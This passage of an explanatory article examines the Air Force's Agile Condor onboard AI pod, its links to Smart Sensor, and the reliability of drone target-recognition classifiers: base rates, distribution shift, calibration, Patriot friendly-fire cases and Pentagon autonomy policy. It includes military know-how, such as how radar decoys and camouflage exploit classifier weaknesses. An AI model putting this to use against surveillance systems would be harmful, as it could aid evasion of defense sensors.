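At the same briefing, Boyd connected the pod with two larger efforts. Project Maven is a Pentagon program that developed AI to analyze drone video and reduce intelligence analysts' workload. Smart Sensor was the center's own project to put AI on the drone itself. Boyd said Smart Sensor was "interacting with" Maven and the Air Force on the development of Agile Condor. His remark and Mulchandani's came from officials in charge of the work and are the firmest evidence of a link, but they do not establish that Maven's software ran in the pod.

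The link is harder to trace after Smart Sensor received its own funding. General Atomics did not mention Agile Condor when it announced its $93.3 million Smart Sensor contract in November 2020. The equipment it listed for the MQ-9 included the Lynx radar, a system for detecting other radars, and Metis, a program through which operators set mission goals and receive alerts. A spokesman for the center said that the project would add onboard processing to reduce the data that drones need to transmit, according to Defense Daily's *General Atomics Receives $93 Million To Work On JAIC's 'Smart Sensor'*. Agile Condor had the same purpose and used the same aircraft type, radar and contractor. These similarities would make the pod easy to reuse, but they do not show that Smart Sensor used it.

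Smart Sensor flew in April and May 2022. By then the Pentagon had merged the center into its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which ran the tests with an Air Force developmental test squadron, according to SatNews' *DoD CDAO Partners with USAF to Conduct Developmental Test Flight* (2022). The software package, called the "Brain", came from work with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and General Atomics worked on the autonomy framework. Wash100's *CDAO, Air Force Test AI-Enabled 'Smart Sensor' Autonomous Tech on UAS* quotes Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, the center's former director, as saying that the team had completed "most of their technical objectives". This implies that it missed some, but he did not identify them in the quoted remarks. He also spoke of the system moving toward "program transition to the Services", the step at which a military branch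 takes over a prototype and pays for it.

The next year, Smart Sensor went on a 90-day deployment for US Indo-Pacific Command. In *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024), General Atomics called the demonstration at sea successful but again gave no figures. The announcement concerned a second contract, worth $94.8 million, for further research, development and testing of Smart Sensor, which was still a prototype three and a half years after the first contract. The aim was now a system that could work on any type of aircraft and communicate with others.

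The second contract was due to end on March 31, 2026. There appears to be no public account of its outcome and no announcement that a military service has adopted Smart Sensor. Even if a service has adopted it, that would not mean Agile Condor had entered service, because the pod does not appear in either contract announcement.

### Present status

There is no public sign that the Air Force has put Agile Condor into regular use. The aircraft it flew on, the MQ-9, may be part of the reason. FlightGlobal reported in 2020 that the Air Force planned to stop buying MQ-9s, after the type had proved vulnerable to anti-aircraft missiles. The existing fleet could still carry the pod, but a service has less reason to invest in new equipment for an aircraft it plans to stop buying.

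SRC still sells the technology, and its product page does not name a military unit that uses it. In one example on the page, several Agile Condor computers mounted in vehicles process video from 100 drones at once. This would reduce analysts' work, but the drones would have to transmit all their video to the vehicles. Avoiding that transmission was one of the original reasons for putting the computer on the aircraft.

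## How far the onboard classifier can be trusted

Most of the ground a surveillance drone flies over contains nothing its operators are looking for. When targets are this rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alerts.

### Rare targets

Take an invented case. Software cuts a large photograph into 24,000 image chips, about as many as in AFRL's TrueNorth test, and 10 of them contain a target. The classifier detects 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other chips:

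true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
false alerts: 23,990 × 0.01 ≈ 240
share of alerts that are right: 9 ÷ 249 ≈ 3.6%

This classifier labels about 23,759 of the 24,000 chips correctly, an accuracy of 99%. A program that never raised an alert would score 99.96%, because it would be wrong only about the 10 targets. Accuracy is therefore of little use to an operator, who needs to know how likely an alert is to be real (precision, here 3.6%) and what share of the targets set off an alert (recall, here 90%).

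Precision also depends on the proportion of targets in the test. Given 500 targets and 500 other objects, the same classifier would raise 450 true alerts and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be right. For even half of its alerts on the photograph to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 2,700.

Tracking can reduce false alerts. If the software reports only what it detects in two successive images, and its errors in the two are unrelated, it will raise about eight true alerts and two or three false ones. But the errors usually are related, because a shed that looks like a truck in one image will probably look like a truck in the next.

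False alerts would harm the pod's bandwidth savings less than its other purposes. Over the 10-megabit link in the earlier illustration, 249 small chips take about three seconds to send, compared with a minute for the whole photograph. But an operator who spends five seconds on each chip needs 21 minutes to check them all.

American Patriot air-defense batteries faced a similar imbalance in Iraq in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. One Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew fired, killing the two men in the jet. The rarity of missile attacks was only part of the cause, since the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed.

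### MSTAR and changed conditions

The invented case uses fixed rates of 90% and 1%, but a real classifier's error rates depend on how closely new images resemble the ones it learned from. A different radar, season, viewing angle or type of vehicle can make the new images differ from the training images, which is called distribution shift.

MSTAR, the collection AFRL used in its published radar experiments, tests for very little of this. Vineyard, Aimone and colleagues (2022), in *Spiking Neural Approaches to SAR ATR*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, list 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images of ten vehicle types. The radar looked down at the vehicles at 17 degrees for the training images and at 15 degrees for the test images. The effect of so small a change is easy to estimate from the radar shadow, the dark patch behind an object that the beam cannot reach. On flat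 ground its length is:

shadow length = height ÷ tan(angle)

A vehicle 2.5 meters high casts a shadow 8.2 meters long at a radar depression angle of 17 degrees and 9.3 meters long at 15 degrees. At 45 degrees the shadow is only 2.5 meters long, so a classifier that relies on the long shadow would lose an important clue. It might still perform poorly at that angle even if it scored well on MSTAR.

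The standard ten-class test also contains only vehicles. It measures how well a classifier distinguishes a T-72 tank from a bulldozer, but not how often it raises false alarms on sheds, fences and bare rock, which mattered most in the hypothetical case.

Vineyard and colleagues also used a harder collection, SAMPLE, in which the training images are computer simulations of vehicles and the test images are real radar measurements. They trained three common types of neural network on each collection. All three reached 100% on their training images, but their results on the test images differed widely:

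| Network | MSTAR | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 99.2% | 81.5% |
| ResNet50 | 99.5% | 85.9% |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 89.1% |

ResNet50 made about one error in 190 images on MSTAR and one in seven on SAMPLE. VGG16 was the worst of the three networks on MSTAR but the best on SAMPLE, so a developer who chose a network by its MSTAR score would have missed the best one for SAMPLE. The move from simulated to real images probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because SAMPLE also has fewer than half as many training images as MSTAR and shares only five of its ten vehicle types with it.

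Developers have to train on simulated images of some military targets because they cannot easily collect pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every angle. The radar also causes problems. Vineyard (2019), in *Neural-Inspired Approaches and Implementations for Automatic Target Recognition*, lists unknown sensor types among the challenges, along with speckle, the grainy pattern that radar produces even on uniform ground. Agile Condor processed data from the MQ-9's Lynx radar. Those images would have been unlike the ones a network trained only on MSTAR had learned from, but neither General Atomics nor SRC has said what training data the flight software used.

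An opponent can also create distribution shift on purpose. A cheap reflector made of three metal plates joined at right angles sends a radar beam straight back toward its source, so it can look as bright as a vehicle. Netting or an unusual arrangement of equipment can change the outline of a real vehicle. Random test images do not measure this risk, because an opponent will look for whatever the classifier handles worst. None of the public accounts of Agile Condor's flights mentions a test against decoys or camouflage.

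### Confidence and calibration

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described how distribution shift had affected an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first looked for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an oblique angle. It then looked for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Simpson said its accuracy in the second case was "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence was 90%.

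Simpson did not name the program in his reported remarks, and no public evidence connects it with Agile Condor. He gave round figures from memory and did not give the number of images or the accuracy under the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which of them caused the failure. But it is an unusually frank account for a military official to give, and a reconnaissance drone could easily meet the same conditions.

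Simpson was more worried by the program's overconfidence than by its low accuracy. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 detections it reports at 90% confidence are correct. In Simpson's example, only about 25 were. If the program had reported 25% confidence, an operator would have known to check every result. Instead, an operator who filtered out detections below 80% confidence would still have seen nearly all the mistakes.

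The way many neural networks calculate confidence helps to explain such errors. The network gives each class *k* a raw score *zₖ*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

*pₖ* = e^(*zₖ*) ÷ Σ e^(*zⱼ*)

The sum covers all the network's classes. Scores of 6, 3 and 2 become about 94%, 5% and 2%. Apart from rounding, the percentages always add up to 100, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. The formula does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data. Simpson did not say whether his program worked this way.

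Developers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by the same number before applying the formula. With a divisor of 3, the 94% above falls to 61%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. To find the right divisor, developers need labelled images from the conditions in which the system will be used. The operator most needs the correction when the viewing angle changes, but a correction set on images from one angle may fail at another.

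"That's not the algorithm's fault," Simpson said. "It's because we fed it the wrong training data." He added that the result was no reason for the Air Force to stop developing AI for target detection. More varied data would probably have raised the accuracy, but it would not fully fix the overconfidence, because no training set covers every sensor, angle and disguise. A program also needs some way to recognize that an image is unfamiliar and hand it to a person.

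### Discarded data and lost links

An analyst can reject the 240 false alerts in the invented case. The classifier also missed the tenth target, and that error is harder to correct if the aircraft never sends the target's image.

Public sources don't establish whether Agile Condor stores the full data for a later search. The War Zone wrote that the pod would discard "empty" imagery, which could mean that the pod deletes the data or only that it doesn't transmit them. The passages the site quotes from a 2018 SRC white paper don't clarify which. The camera in the earlier illustration would produce 5.4 terabytes of data in a 20-hour flight, which a few modern solid-state drives can hold, but wide-area surveillance systems collect far more.

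Even with the data on the ground, finding missed targets takes work. Checking a random 1% of the rejected chips would mean looking at about 240 of them, with only a 1% chance of seeing the missed target. Placing vehicles at known positions before a test flight and counting how many the software reports is more efficient. This gives the miss rate for those vehicles under those conditions, but not for the vehicles an enemy will use.

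Analysts miss things too, and SRC argues in its white paper that the pod "ensures that all data collected is reviewed quickly". Suppose analysts have time to review only a fifth of the imagery but make no mistakes. If targets are equally likely to be anywhere, they will find 2 of the 10, while the software in the invented case will find 9. The software also leaves them 249 chips to examine instead of 24,000. Real analysts do better than this comparison suggests, because they look first where they expect targets. The software's misses may also follow a pattern. If it cannot recognize a certain launcher from above, it may miss that launcher on every flight.

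A lost link removes the analyst altogether. In the 2015 concept of operations, the aircraft would then use its own recognition results to avoid threats. A false alarm would cost it a detour, while a miss might cost it the aircraft. If *p* is the probability that a threat is real, the detour is worthwhile when:

*p* > cost of detour ÷ (cost of detour + cost of loss)

If losing the aircraft is 100 times as bad as a detour, the aircraft should avoid anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a real threat. In the invented case, 3.6% of the alerts are right, so the average alert is above that threshold. But there are 249 alerts in one photograph, and a drone that avoided them all might have no route left. To avoid only the likeliest threats, it would need better-calibrated probabilities, because otherwise it might fly over a missile battery to which the software had assigned a probability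 of 0.1%. Boyd's plan for the pod was safer in this respect, because the aircraft would keep watching targets it had been following before the link failed.

### The person who approves the target

In their 2015 slides, Barnell and Raymond reserved the human-out-of-the-loop mode for surveillance and survival, neither of which involves an attack. The War Zone wrote in 2020 that the Air Force insisted a person would always stay in the loop, however autonomous its drones became. The site was discussing decisions to strike, and on those the two accounts are compatible, although the Air Force's position, taken literally, would rule out the mode entirely.

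The protection an operator provides depends on having the time and information to disagree with the system. In a second Patriot accident in Iraq, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted by Brookings. The pilot died. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's study of the Patriot incidents, later wrote that people are very poor at supervising an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

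The operator's information may also be incomplete. The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked a full picture of the airspace because they were waiting for their communications equipment. An operator who receives only an image chip, a label and a 90% confidence score also lacks context. The surrounding image, the radar and video views together, and a record of how often such alerts have been right would give the operator better grounds to reject an alert.

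### What Pentagon rules require

The main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon last reissued on January 25, 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed aircraft that a crew flies remotely. According to the definitions in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected.

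According to the Department of Defense's summary of its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The directive also calls for rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic operational tests. A score on the MSTAR set of radar images alone would fall far short of these requirements.

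"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a looser standard than a person in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a Defense Department official cited the directive when stating that an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may accurately describe practice, but the directive's definitions include weapons that need no operator once active.

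As a nomination system, Agile Condor carries no weapon and leaves the choice of target to an operator, so it isn't an autonomous weapon under these definitions. It might still be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, a category the directive defines to include weapon systems that identify potential targets and cue them to operators. The MQ-9 can carry missiles, and the directive would probably apply to the combination if the pod proposed targets for them, but probably not if the pod only sent reports to an intelligence center. The Pentagon's position is unknown because it declines to discuss reviews under the directive for any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

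Specialists disagree about whether the policy should cover more systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write that AI systems that recommend targets to commanders "are not weapon systems", because people then decide whether to proceed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs weapons. Its formal wording would leave out a pod that only makes proposals, because it still requires the software to act without an operator. But CSIS also wants to cover anything "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include a pod that nominates targets.

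The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it by September 3 and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and Horowitz and Kahn's October article still links to the 2023 text. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that a rushed update could weaken testing, and asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by the weapons themselves.

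Congress was still considering its own safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such records would help investigators trace a false alert, but they would reveal a missed target only if they also covered the images the software rejected. The bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

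Testing before deployment cannot catch every distribution shift, so someone also has to monitor the system in use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines encourage such monitoring but do not have the force of a department instruction.
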